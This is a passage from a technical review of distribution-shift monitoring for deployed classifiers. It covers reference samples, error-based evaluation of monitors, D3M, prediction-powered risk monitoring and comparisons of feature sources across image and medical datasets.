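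Block resampling is a standard technique for time series, but the monitoring studies discussed here did not test it. It also needs enough separate recordings. Setting a threshold that 1% of normal windows exceed requires at least several hundred stretches of data, and stretches from one sunny afternoon will not show how much the scores vary between days.

### Use held-out data as the reference

A network's extra confidence on its training images can cause frequent false alarms if the monitor uses those images as its reference. Suppose the network's top-class probability averages 0.94 on training images and 0.90 on new ones from the same source. The monitor will measure a drop of 0.04 even though the source hasn't changed. With the standard deviation from the first example, a window of 100 ordinary images will trigger an alarm 85% of the time, and a larger window will trigger one even more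 often. Latent features can show the same gap between training and new images, as they did in Betthauser and colleagues' MNIST experiments.

The reference sample should therefore be held out from training. Kuang and Xia's guarantee in effect requires this, because the scoring rule must be fixed before anyone sees the reference data. The network's entropy doesn't meet this condition if the network was trained on the reference images. Other choices, such as which layer to monitor or which PCA components to keep, must also be made without the reference data.

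An engineer with enough data can divide it into three parts after training: one to fit the PCA or other scoring rule, one to serve as the reference sample, and one to supply the windows that set the threshold. Each recording should go entirely into one part, because splitting neighbouring frames from one journey across parts will make the parts look more alike than independent data would.

### When to rebuild the reference sample

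Retraining the network makes the stored activations useless. In two networks with the same design and accuracy, the same neuron can respond to different patterns, so their features can differ greatly on the same images. The softmax probabilities change too, because a retrained network may be more or less confident than the old one. Retraining also replaces the scoring rule, which both sequential tests above require to be fixed.

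After retraining, an engineer has to run the reference images through the new network, refit any PCA, and set the threshold again. The engineer can reuse the old reference images only if they still represent normal conditions and are not in the new training set. The second condition is easy to overlook because engineers often retrain on all the data they have.

Smaller changes, such as fine-tuning the network, compressing it to run on cheaper hardware, or resizing images differently, also require new reference activations. A network that keeps learning while in use has no stable reference. Dolin and colleagues raise a related objection to continual learning in medicine, where regulators expect reproducible versions of a model. Storing the reference sample and threshold with the version of the network they belong to avoids mismatches.

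When the inputs change permanently, as when a hospital replaces its scanner, new data should replace the old reference sample if labelled cases show that the network still works well. Otherwise the monitor will keep raising alarms about a known change. But the monitor should not add new data to its reference automatically, because it would then gradually come to treat a slow deterioration as normal.

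An alarm alone is not enough to decide whether to retrain. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) suggests retraining when the gambler's wealth exceeds a chosen level. The software described in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) raises an alarm at a wealth of 1,000 and leaves the response to the user. The second approach is safer for a monitor without labels, because the alarm is evidence that the scores have changed, not of why. If the cause is a broken camera, retraining on its data could make the network worse.

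## Checking that alarms track the model's errors

A monitor with valid p-values rarely raises an alarm when nothing has changed, but its alarms may not coincide with the network's mistakes. SafeML's distances, for instance, followed the error only loosely when shifts were moderate. To check a monitor against errors, an engineer needs labelled data and a rule for what counts as a correct alarm.

### Scoring monitors on errors

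Guérin and colleagues judge a monitor by how well it detects out-of-model-scope inputs, so an alarm is correct only if the network's answer is wrong. The usual OOD target depends only on the data, so it would stay the same if a much worse network replaced the one in use.

Even a perfect OOD detector can therefore reject correct answers on foreign inputs and accept wrong answers on familiar ones.

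To measure both effects, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the true labels "familiar" and "foreign" as its output. The familiar images came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and SVHN (house numbers). They paired each of these collections with nine foreign sets: three collections with unfamiliar classes, three altered versions of the test images (brightness, blur and pixelation) and three adversarial attacks. With two networks, a DenseNet and a ResNet, this made 54 scenarios.

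Even for unfamiliar classes, the perfect detector caught less than 93% of the network's errors in the median scenario. It caught a smaller share under the alterations and attacks, where it also rejected many correct answers.

The brightness figures given earlier for a ResNet-34 illustrate how such numbers arise. The network makes 630 errors on 10,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 4,480 on the same images at brightness level 3. A perfect OOD detector rejects all the bright images and no others, so it catches 4,480 of the 5,110 errors, or 88%, but the network misclassifies only 45% of the images it rejects.

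These results also depend on how common the unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose 1% of a stream of 10,000 images shows unfamiliar classes, and the network gets all 100 wrong, along with about 624 of the 9,900 ordinary images. A perfect OOD detector would catch only 14% of the errors. The same detector looks far more useful on a benchmark with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images.

Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors under both targets. Four used the last layer: the maximum softmax probability, the energy, and each of these combined with ReAct. The other two used penultimate-layer features: the Mahalanobis distance and Outside-the-Box, which stores the smallest box around each class's training features and rejects inputs whose features fall outside the box.

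For each pair of monitors, a Wilcoxon signed-rank test checked whether one was consistently better across the 54 scenarios. Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of the model's errors, but it did not stand out in the same way at catching out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. The benefit of adding ReAct was also easier to see when monitors were judged on errors. An engineer who chose a monitor from the OOD results could therefore pick the wrong one for catching errors.

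The scenarios share three image collections and two network designs, so they are not independent, and the exact p-values should be read with some caution. Every monitor except Outside-the-Box used the threshold that gave the best F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of targets caught and the share of alarms that are right. Finding that threshold requires labels, so the comparison shows the best these monitors could achieve.

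Scoring monitors on the model's errors also suggests building them without the training images that the model misclassified. The ResNet misclassified 127 of its 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and many of these appeared as outliers in a two-dimensional map of the features. A single outlier can stretch an Outside-the-Box boundary a long way. Leaving out the misclassified images takes almost no extra work, though it raised the share of errors caught only slightly, from 75% to 77% on average. The share of correct alarms stayed at 68%, although the Wilcoxon test detected a slight decline.

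### Rejecting answers that happen to be right

Guérin and colleagues accept that when an OOD detector flags an input from an unfamiliar class, it is never a false alarm, because the network cannot classify that input correctly. There is also a good case for rejecting some unfamiliar inputs that the network classifies correctly.

Suppose a traffic-sign network is right about 60% of signs in fog, and its output can't be used to tell the right answers from the wrong ones. If a wrong answer is ten times as harmful as handing control to the driver, accepting a foggy sign causes 0.4 × 10 = 4 units of harm on average, while rejecting it causes 1. The car should therefore reject every foggy sign, including the 60% that the network would have got right. A score that counts the rejection of those 60% as mistakes penalises the car for a sensible decision.

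The engineer may not know the 60% figure. If all the test images show clear weather, the engineer can infer little from them about accuracy in fog, and the fog's unfamiliarity may be the only warning available. Evaluation on errors is similarly limited to the kinds of error that someone has collected and labelled. This is a reason to keep unfamiliar inputs as a separate target, as Dario and colleagues do.

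In the fog example, however, the reason to reject an input is still how likely an error is and how serious it would be. The example supports weighting errors by their consequences more than counting foreign images. The best policy is to choose between monitors by how well they catch errors, and to report separately how well they detect unfamiliar inputs, as a check on situations for which no labelled errors exist.

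Errors can be ambiguous too. Guérin and colleagues ask whether one heavily brightened image of a dog is still a dog. They raise this as a problem for defining OOD inputs, but it also affects their own target, the model's errors, because we can't definitely say whether a prediction is wrong when the correct label is unclear.

### An evaluation procedure

An engineer can evaluate a monitor of single inputs as follows:

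1. Fix the network, the monitor and its threshold using only data from normal conditions.
2. Collect labelled test data from normal conditions and from several natural shifts, such as another hospital, another season or a new camera. Artificial noise is a useful addition but a poor substitute.
3. Run the network and mark each answer as right or wrong.
4. Run the monitor and count the alarms on right and wrong answers.
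5. For each shift separately, report the share of errors caught, the share of correct outputs lost and the share of alarms that are right.
6. Calculate the accuracy of the whole system, including whatever takes over after an alarm.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 with a simple alternative, such as the maximum softmax probability, at a threshold that loses the same share of correct outputs under normal conditions.

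For a monitor that checks windows of inputs, the engineer instead labels a window harmful if accuracy in it has fallen by more than a chosen tolerance, and harmless otherwise. The test should also include harmless shifts, because without them a monitor that raises an alarm at every change would get a perfect score.

The test data must contain enough errors. If a monitor catches 60% of 500 errors, the standard error of that figure is about 2 percentage points. With 20 errors it is 11 points, which is too large to tell most monitors apart.

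Suppose a network makes 500 errors on 10,000 inputs, and a monitor catches 60% of the errors and flags 5% of the correct outputs.

| | Network wrong | Network right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 300 | 475 | 775 |
| No alarm | 200 | 9,025 | 9,225 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Only 300 of the 775 alarms, or about 39%, are right. Most are false despite the 5% false-alarm rate because there are 19 times as many correct outputs as errors. The monitor is still informative, since random alarms would be right 5% of the time.

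The share of correct alarms depends heavily on how often the network makes errors. If the same monitor were used on a network that made 100 errors in 10,000 inputs, about 11% of its alarms would be correct. With 2,000 errors, 75% would be correct. A test set full of difficult images can therefore make alarms look much more reliable than they will be in ordinary use.

The whole system's accuracy depends on what happens after an alarm. The network is right on 97.8% of the 9,225 accepted outputs, compared with 95% of all outputs. If a human handles the other 775 inputs and is always right, 200 errors remain and overall accuracy is 98%. If the fallback is right 80% of the time, it adds 155 errors and overall accuracy is 96.5%. If it is right less than about 61% of the time, the system is less accurate than it would be with no monitor, because the network itself is right on 475 of those 775 inputs.

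### D3M: disagreement between plausible models

Tests on labelled data cover past shifts, but labels are often missing once the system is in use. Nguyen and colleagues designed D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring) to detect harmful shifts from unlabelled inputs.

Many classifiers can fit the same training data. If all the training photographs of cars and trucks were taken in daylight, classifiers that fit them well will usually agree on a new daylight photograph. They may disagree on night photographs, because the training data don't determine how to classify them. A rise in disagreement therefore suggests that the network may be less accurate. If traffic merely changes from mostly cars to mostly trucks, the classifiers should continue to agree, and the monitor should not raise an alarm.

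D3M measures this disagreement with the last layer described earlier, which produces a mean and a variance for each logit. Training rewards a high probability for the correct class and penalises distributions far from a standard normal. The network's normal predictions come from softmax probabilities averaged over many draws of the logits. To calibrate the monitor, D3M takes many random windows of held-out inputs and, for each window, records the highest disagreement rate among the sampled sets of labels. The alarm threshold is a high quantile of these rates, such as the 90th percentile.

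Suppose a window has 20 inputs and the program draws three sets of labels, which differ from the normal predictions on 2, 4 and 8 inputs. The maximum disagreement is 8/20, or 0.40. If 90% of the calibration windows had a maximum below 0.30, the monitor raises an alarm.

Because only the last layer varies, most draws would agree with the normal prediction. D3M adds variety by dividing the logits by a temperature before the softmax and by sampling a label instead of taking the most probable one. After calibration it needs no stored training data, which helps if privacy rules prevent a hospital from keeping patient records next to the monitor.

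In theory, D3M searches the plausible classifiers for the one that disagrees most with the network. The implementation instead gives each input its own independent distribution of logits, so a set of sampled labels need not match the behaviour of any single classifier. The expected disagreement in a set is the average, over the window, of one minus the temperature-adjusted probability of the predicted class. In practice, D3M is therefore closely related to a test of average confidence, and it can also miss confident errors.

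### What D3M guarantees

Nguyen and colleagues prove their guarantees for an idealised version with two classes and independent inputs, assuming that the rule for the correct answer stays the same. A classifier counts as plausible if its error on the original data is no higher than the network's error limit. A shift counts as deteriorating if at least one plausible classifier disagrees with the network more often on the new data than on the old.

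If the true labelling rule is among the plausible classifiers, this definition covers every real loss of accuracy. The network's error rate is how often it disagrees with the true rule, so a higher error rate means more disagreement with at least one plausible classifier.

An alarm does not necessarily mean that the model has become less accurate. When two classifiers disagree on an input, at least one is wrong, but it may not be the one in use. Nguyen and colleagues try to guarantee a fall in accuracy by requiring disagreement to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is a small error term and κ is an upper limit on the total variation distance between the old and new inputs. Total variation distance is the largest change in the probability of any event, including the event that the two classifiers disagree, so disagreement can never rise by more than κ. No real shift can therefore meet the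 condition, and the proof does not establish that an alarm means lower accuracy.

The guarantee against false alarms has a practical limit as well. For an alarm level α, the false-alarm rate is at most

α + (1 − α) × O(exp(−*n*ε₀² + *d*)).

Here *n* is the number of training examples, ε₀ is a safety margin between measured and true error, and *d* is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the model family can label in every possible way. The second term is small only if *n*ε₀² is well above *d*. With a VC dimension of one million and a margin of 1 percentage point, this condition requires more than ten billion training examples. The bound can be useful for simple models, but it is of little use for a large neural network.

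D3M can also miss a deteriorating shift, because it compares only the maximum disagreement before and after the shift. Suppose the plausible classifier that disagrees most with the network does so on 8% of both old and new inputs, while the true rule disagrees with the network on 4% of the old inputs and 7% of the new ones. The network's accuracy has fallen from 96% to 93%, but the maximum disagreement is still 8%. Nguyen and colleagues prove that in cases like this the chance of an alarm is no more than roughly the false-alarm level, however much data the monitor has. A more accurate network makes such cases less likely by narrowing the range of plausible classifiers.

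### D3M's results

The main experiments used three natural shifts that lower accuracy. In UCI Heart Disease, the new patients come from different hospitals. CIFAR-10.1 is a second set of test images for CIFAR-10 that researchers put together in a subtly different way. Camelyon17 contains microscope images of lymph nodes from hospitals that stain and photograph their slides differently. The table gives the share of shifts that each method detected with 10, 20 and 50 new inputs, at an alarm level of 10%.

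| Method | UCI Heart Disease | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 0.38 / 0.25 / 0.69 | 0.40 / 0.45 / 0.74 | 0.89 / 0.93 / 0.99 |
| Detectron | 0.24 / 0.57 / 0.82 | 0.37 / 0.54 / 0.83 | 0.97 / 1.00 / 0.96 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.13 / 0.32 / 0.64 | 0.33 / 0.52 / 0.68 | 0.14 / 0.26 / 0.82 |
| Black box shift detection | 0.13 / 0.22 / 0.46 | 0.07 / 0.05 / 0.12 | 0.16 / 0.38 / 0.87 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.11 / 0.36 / 0.66 | 0.05 / 0.03 / 0.04 | 0.16 / 0.40 / 0.89 |
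| MMD with a learned kernel | 0.09 / 0.12 / 0.27 | 0.24 / 0.10 / 0.05 | 0.42 / 0.62 / 0.69 |

Detectron also relies on disagreement, fine-tuning models to disagree with the original network on new data while still agreeing with it on the training data. It beat D3M in six of the nine comparisons, but while the system is in use, it needs the training data and a round of fine-tuning, whereas D3M needs only ordinary runs of the network.

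The best evidence for measuring disagreement comes from CIFAR-10.1. With 50 images, black box shift detection and the Mahalanobis distance raised alarms about as often as expected by chance, or less often, while D3M, which measures disagreement, detected the shift 74% of the time.

D3M was less stable than the other methods. On the heart data, its detection rate fell when the window grew from 10 to 20 patients, and with 50 patients the rate's standard deviation over ten runs was 0.33. The temperature also needs careful tuning, because setting it too high can cause alarms on nearly every window, shifted or not.

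All three shifts in the table are harmful, so they cannot show whether D3M ignores harmless ones. To check this, Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict whether patients would die within 14 days, then tested it on records from successive half-years. Its performance hardly changed, and D3M raised few alarms compared with the other methods. In a second test, they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added growing shares of other age groups. Performance clearly fell, and every method detected the change. The first test supports D3M's main claim, but it covers only one harmless shift in one collection of records.

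### What no monitor without labels can detect

As explained earlier, pure concept shift leaves the distributions at every layer unchanged, so no monitor can detect it without labels or some other information about the correct answers. Suppose a network is 95% accurate until the operators decide that pickups, which make up 20% of the images, count as trucks. If the network still calls them cars, its accuracy falls to about 76%. But everything an unlabelled monitor computes has the same distribution as before, so

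P(alarm | definition changed) = P(alarm | nothing changed).

If the monitor has a false-alarm rate of 5%, it detects the new definition 5% of the time, even with a million unlabelled images.

Labelling 20 randomly chosen inputs would usually reveal a drop in accuracy from 95% to 76%. If an engineer raises an alarm when the model gets at least 4 of the 20 wrong, the probability of an alarm is 1.6% at 95% accuracy and about 74% at 76% accuracy.

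When the inputs do change, a monitor can detect the shift, but determining whether it is harmful still requires labels or an assumption about how the old labels extend to the new inputs. Zheng and colleagues showed this with their example of two systems that differ only on new inputs.

### Prediction-powered risk monitoring

Labels solve this problem but cost money, so getting more information from each one is useful. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few true labels with many labels from a helper model, which can be a larger network, a language model or even the monitored network itself.

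The method estimates the risk, which is the average loss. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right answer a loss of 0, the risk is the error rate. The estimate has two parts:

η × (average helper-judged loss on unlabelled inputs) + average of (true loss − η × helper-judged loss) on labelled inputs.

The first part uses the helper's labels as if they were true. The second corrects for the helper's mistakes, and η sets how much weight the helper gets. Suppose the network's error rate, measured against the helper's labels, is 14% on the unlabelled inputs and 13% on the labelled inputs, where the true error rate is 18%. With η = 1, the estimate is 0.14 + (0.18 − 0.13) = 0.19.

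A poor helper does not bias the estimate, because its average effect in the first part cancels its average effect in the second. A good helper reduces the random variation. The best weight is

η = Cov(true loss, helper-judged loss) / [(1 + *n*/*N*) × Var(helper-judged loss)],

where *n* is the number of labelled inputs and *N* the number of unlabelled ones. Suppose there are 100 labelled and 1,500 unlabelled inputs, both error rates are 20%, and the two losses have a correlation of 0.8. The best weight is then 0.75. The standard error of the estimated risk falls from 4 percentage points to 2.5, the same as with 250 labels and no helper. If the correlation is zero, the best weight is zero and the method uses only the true labels.

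Before release, the monitor computes an upper bound on the normal risk. After release, it computes a lower bound on the average risk since monitoring began, and this bound remains valid however often the monitor checks it. The monitor raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus a tolerance that the engineer chooses. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the error probabilities allowed for the two bounds. In most of the experiments this sum was 25%, which is high for a safety monitor.

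In the first experiment, a ResNet-32 classified CIFAR-10 images with gradually increasing noise. The monitor received one labelled and 15 unlabelled images at each step, and a much deeper ResNet acted as the helper. The risk passed the limit at about step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, and an earlier method that uses only the labels raised one at about step 800. A method without labels never raised an alarm.

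The label-free method measures how often the network is uncertain. If the network is highly uncertain on 12% of new inputs, and was highly uncertain but correct on 4% of trusted inputs, the method counts the remaining 8% as errors. This works only if the rate of correct but uncertain answers has risen by no more than the rate of errors that the uncertainty score misses. Fog could break this assumption by making the network more uncertain but no less accurate, and this could not be detected without labels.

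The second experiment monitored Qwen2-VL-2B, a small language model, on multiple-choice and similar questions. From step 200, the researchers added harder questions, which a larger Qwen model had also failed to answer. The risk passed the limit at about step 280. The new method raised an alarm at about step 500 and the labels-only method at about step 530. In both experiments, the helper saved only 30 to 40 labels before the alarm.

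The alarm came earlier with a better helper model. When Zhang and colleagues adjusted the weight η using recent data, the average alarm came at step 450 with GPT-4.1 as the helper and at step 509 with a small Qwen model. With η fixed at 1, the averages were 461 and 528, so the Qwen model hardly sped up the alarm. A badly chosen η can even delay the alarm, because the correction lets a single estimate fall below 0 or rise above 1, and the bounds have to allow for that wider range.

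The monitored network can act as its own helper, but a loss that only counts errors would then always be zero, because the network's predictions always match its own labels. Zhang and colleagues instead used a squared loss that depends on the softmax probabilities, so an uncertain prediction has a positive loss even against the network's own label. With this loss, the alarm on the noisy images came at about step 760, compared with 790 for the true labels alone.

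Averaging the risk since monitoring began can make the method slow to raise an alarm. Suppose a network's error rate is 10% for 1,000 steps, then jumps to 30%. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the average takes about 333 more steps to pass the 15% limit, even with exact error rates. After 10,000 normal steps, the delay would be about 3,333 steps. A system that runs for years would therefore need to restart the average periodically.

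The guarantee that Zhang and colleagues call assumption-free holds for a helper of any quality, but it does require the labelled and unlabelled inputs to be independent samples from the same distribution at each step. A hospital that labels scans only when a doctor orders a biopsy does not meet this condition, because those patients are more likely to be ill. The hospital should choose a small number of scans at random for expert review. If it also orders labels after an alarm from a monitor that uses no labels, it should keep those cases out of the risk estimate.

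## Choosing between the network's own features and the inputs alone

Most of the monitors described so far test numbers that a network computed from the inputs. According to the data-processing inequality, a result from information theory, that computation can never make two distributions easier to tell apart. If *P* and *Q* are the old and new distributions of the inputs and *f* is any fixed function, such as the first ten layers of a network, then

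*D*(*f*(*P*), *f*(*Q*)) ≤ *D*(*P*, *Q*).

Here *f*(*P*) is the distribution of the activations when the inputs come from *P*, and *D* can be the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the total variation distance or one of many similar measures. The proof is short for total variation, which is the largest change in the probability of any event. Every event in the activations, such as "feature 7 is above 2", is also an event in the inputs, in this case the set of images for which feature 7 is above 2. The largest change over input events therefore cannot be smaller than the largest change over activation events, because the input events include all the activation events and usually more.

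The same reasoning applies to tests, because any test on the activations is also a test on the inputs, with running the network as its first step. The best possible test on the inputs is therefore at least as powerful as the best possible test on the activations. This makes it puzzling that monitors gain anything by using the activations.

### Why activations can still give more power

The best test depends on what the shift looks like, which nobody knows in advance, so a monitor has to use a general-purpose test. With a limited number of inputs, such a test loses power when most of the variables it examines have not shifted.

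Suppose each image has 3,072 values, as in CIFAR-10. On trusted data, the values are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. A shift then raises the mean of one value by 0.3. With a window of 100 images and a 5% significance level, a test on that value alone detects the shift 85% of the time. Testing all 3,072 values separately with a Bonferroni correction detects it about 14% of the time. A single test that adds up the squared window means of all the values detects it about 6% of the time, barely more than the false-alarm rate. The evidence is the same in all three cases, but the last two tests also include noise from the other 3,071 values.

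A network that outputs only the value that changes would raise the power from 6% to 85%. If it outputs some other value, the power stays at 5% however many images the monitor collects, whereas either test on all the values would eventually detect the shift. A test on activations cannot detect a shift that leaves their distribution unchanged, so the choice of layer depends on which shifts one expects. The distribution stays unchanged in complete feature collapse, and also when images change only in ways that training made the network insensitive to.

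Some distances don't satisfy the inequality. For example, doubling all the activations doubles the Wasserstein distance between two sets of them, although it adds no information. An engineer therefore has to compare layers by how often a test on each one detects a shift at the same false-alarm rate, rather than by the size of the distance.

### Raw pixels against reduced data

Rabanser and colleagues measured this trade-off on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They tested the raw pixels and several reduced versions of each image. PCA, a random projection and two autoencoders each reduced an image to 32 numbers. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. One of the two was untrained, with random weights. The last reduction was the softmax output of a ResNet-18 trained to classify the images.

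The ten shifts were noise at three strengths, a mixture of rotation, movement and zoom at three strengths, an adversarial attack, the removal of images from one class, and two combinations of geometric changes with a change in the class proportions. The researchers set the share of affected images to 10%, 50% or 100%, used eight sample sizes from 10 to 10,000, and repeated everything on five random splits. The table shows the percentage of shifts detected. The KS tests used a Bonferroni correction, and MMD was too slow for 10,000 images.

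| Data tested | KS with 100 / 1,000 / 10,000 images | MMD with 100 / 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 36 / 54 / 72 | 28 / 55 |
| PCA | 36 / 54 / 63 | 38 / 55 |
| Random projection | 27 / 55 / 68 | 31 / 54 |
| Untrained autoencoder | 33 / 56 / 77 | 43 / 61 |
| Trained autoencoder | 38 / 55 / 69 | 38 / 59 |
| Softmax probabilities | 47 / 70 / 79 | 35 / 50 |

With KS tests and 100 images, only the classifier's softmax probabilities detected shift clearly better than the raw pixels. PCA cut the number of tests from hundreds or thousands to 32 without improving detection, so the milder Bonferroni correction can't explain the classifier's advantage. That advantage must have come at least partly from what the classifier had learned about the images.

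The MMD results support the opposite conclusion. At 100 images, every reduction beat the raw pixels, and the best one used an untrained network, so reducing the number of dimensions was evidently enough to help. MMD may work poorly on softmax probabilities because a confident network puts nearly all the probability on one class. Most pairs of images from different classes are then about equally far apart, and a kernel with its bandwidth set to that distance barely changes when the network becomes slightly less confident.

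The raw pixels partly caught up as the sample size increased, as expected from the inequality. With 10,000 images and KS tests, they were 7 points behind the softmax probabilities but ahead of PCA, the random projection and the trained autoencoder.

The best method also depended on the shift. With 100 images, KS tests on softmax probabilities detected 67% of the medium-strength geometric changes, and MMD on the untrained autoencoder detected 40%. For the strongest noise, they detected 63% and 70%, respectively. Each percentage comes from only 30 tests (two image collections, three shares of affected images and five splits), so the difference for noise is two tests.

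Some of the detected shifts were harmless. COIL-100 contains photographs of 100 objects from all sides. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on angles from 0° to 175° and gave it new photographs from 180° to 355°. The tests clearly detected the change, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. The tests also detected a harmless difference between MNIST's standard training and test sets, where the sixes lean slightly to the right in the training set and are more open in the test set.

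To judge whether the shift was harmful, the researchers trained a second classifier to tell old images from new ones. They then checked the original network's answers on the new images that the second classifier was most certain about. This requires far fewer labels than checking every image, but it tends to exaggerate the loss of accuracy because it selects the most unusual images.

### Monitors built on general-purpose vision models

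The untrained autoencoder's results suggest that useful features need not come from the guarded network. A vision foundation model is a large network trained on a broad range of images so that others can reuse its features. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues built monitors from four such models: CLIP, which learned to match images with text; DINO and DINOv2, which learned from images without labels; and Grounding DINO, which finds objects that a text describes.

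They ran the training images from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, through each model without changing its weights, which gave between 512 and 1,536 features per image. They then fitted a distribution to these features and scored each new image by how probable its features were under that distribution. A normalising flow usually worked best. This is an invertible network that learns to turn the features into a standard normal distribution, whose density is easy to calculate.

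For comparison, they applied seven existing scores to a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes to assign a class to every pixel. The table gives each score's AUROC for telling foreign images from ordinary Cityscapes images. GradNorm measures the size of the network's gradients.

| Monitor | Real obstacles | Artificially inserted objects | Artificial fog | Artificial rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
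| Segmentation network, energy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Segmentation network, entropy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Segmentation network, nearest neighbours | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Segmentation network, GradNorm | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, flow | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| CLIP ResNet-50, flow | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Grounding DINO, flow | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

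Grounding DINO did best on all four kinds of image without any information from the segmentation network. Its large lead is evidence that a network's own activations are not the best place to look for inputs the network can't handle.

Keser and colleagues also tested whether the score predicts errors. They took segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes and tested them on images from the Indian Driving Dataset, using Grounding DINO to score how familiar each image was. They measured performance by mean intersection over union, which divides the overlap between the predicted and true areas of each class by the total area that either covers, then averages over the classes. Keeping only the most familiar quarter of the images raised mean intersection over union from 43.6% to 49.4% for a network built on ResNet-50, and by 4 to 5 points for two others. Average accuracy per class rose by only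 1 to 2 points.

The score therefore contains some information about errors, but a threshold based on ordinary images would not have used it. In a longer version of the study, a threshold that accepted 95% of the Cityscapes images rejected practically every Indian image, including those that the networks handled relatively well. The longer version also describes setting the threshold with a few known foreign images, which an engineer may not have.

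The comparison doesn't show whether the outside models' advantage comes from their features or from the scoring method, because it changes both. The researchers fitted normalising flows to the features of outside models but not to those of the segmentation network. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet also did well with a flow, and beat CLIP's ResNet-50 on fog and rain, so much of the advantage could come from the flow. The nearest-neighbour score performed poorly on the segmentation network's features, but it is a different method, so this result doesn't show how well a flow would work on them.

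The filtering experiment also lacks a comparison with the segmentation network's own confidence, so it does not show which predicts errors better. An engineer also can't count on choosing the best combination in advance. Replacing the flow with a simple average similarity lowered Grounding DINO's AUROC for inserted objects from 0.99 to 0.60. Real rain was also harder to detect than artificial drops on the lens. With the flow and a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary images, Grounding DINO accepted 35% of the images with real rain and none with artificial drops.

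### The same distance on different features

Piano, Garcea and colleagues avoided this problem in *Drift Detection for Black Box Deep Learning Models* (2024) by applying the Hellinger distance to every set of features. They compared the guarded network's features with those of other networks, using windows of 1,000 images in which a growing share had changed.

One of the guarded networks found the logo, header, table and footer on invoices. When 10% of the invoices had a new background colour, the network's own features separated changed windows from unchanged ones with an AUROC of 0.975, compared with 0.822 for the features of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. The ImageNet features did better when the change was a picture in the background, with an AUROC of 1.000 at 30% changed invoices, compared with 0.606 for the network's own features.

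The background pictures hardly affected the network's performance. Piano and colleagues suggest that the network suppresses the pictures internally, so a monitor that uses its features is largely insensitive to them too. Advocates of model-specific monitoring hope for this behaviour, but the evidence comes from one network and one nearly harmless shift. Even so, when every invoice had a background picture, the AUROC for the network's own features reached 0.959, so the monitor would probably have raised an alarm.

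For harmful shifts, the monitored network's own features were not always better than another network's. When 10% of the digits were coloured, they could be detected perfectly using the features of a network trained on grey digits, while the features of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 gave an AUROC of 0.590. When 10% or 20% of the images were adversarial, another network's features worked slightly better than the monitored network's own.

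In a related experiment, Oldfield and Im (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, trained monitors to predict a language model's behaviour. Some monitors used the activations from the run that produced the behaviour, and others used the same model's activations on a changed transcript, for example one with different wording or chat formatting. The activations from the original run improved the AUROC by only 0.014 at most over the strongest alternatives. But the study kept the language model fixed, so it does not show that an unrelated model's features would work as well.

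### Two comparisons on medical images

A monitor can also learn from the inputs which differences to look for. In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) trained a new ResNet-50 to tell images collected before a system's release from those collected afterwards. If the new network can tell them apart on held-out images, the distribution has changed. The method needs no diagnoses and no access to the monitored network, but it needs enough new images to train on.

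The study used 130,486 retinal photographs and a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. It compared the trained classifier with KS tests on the grading network's outputs and with an MMD test that learns its kernel. Each shift restricted the new images to one group of patients or one level of image quality, so no single image was unusual.

The trained classifier was the best method overall. After training on 1,000 images, it detected a shift to lower-quality images 81% of the time with 100 test images and every time with 500. The KS tests were just as good at detecting a shift to patients with other eye diseases, and they needed no training images from the new period. But they missed a shift to women only and a shift to Latin American patients only. The classifier detected the shift to women 79% of the time, but only after training on 30,000 images.

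The two shifts that the KS tests on the network's outputs missed barely affected its performance, according to Koch and colleagues' figures. The grading network was 94% accurate at identifying patients who needed referral, with a sensitivity of 66%, and both figures were the same for women, for Latin American patients and for the whole test set.

The output test was also weak at detecting a shift to lower-quality images, which did reduce accuracy. Accuracy over the five disease grades was 87% on all images and 84% on the lower-quality ones. As the quality shift became milder, the output test lost power faster than the trained classifier did. Accuracy can therefore fall even when the output test finds no shift.

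In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues compared sources of features more directly. On chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, they applied the same MMD test to the features of five ResNet-50 networks: the guarded network, one with random weights, one trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and two trained without labels (self-supervised learning). They also ran KS tests on the guarded network's outputs.

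The output test was clearly best at detecting changes in how common a disease was. With 1,000 images, the feature tests detected less than half of these changes on average. The feature tests were better at detecting changes in the images themselves. When the mix of mammography scanners changed, the output test detected 25% of the shifts with 250 examinations, while features from every trained network detected at least 80%. When the share of women changed in the chest X-rays, the output test detected less than 5% of the shifts. Features from the self-supervised networks detected an average of 85% with 250 images and all of them with 1,000. The guarded network's own features detected fewer, probably because training had focused them on the diagnosis.

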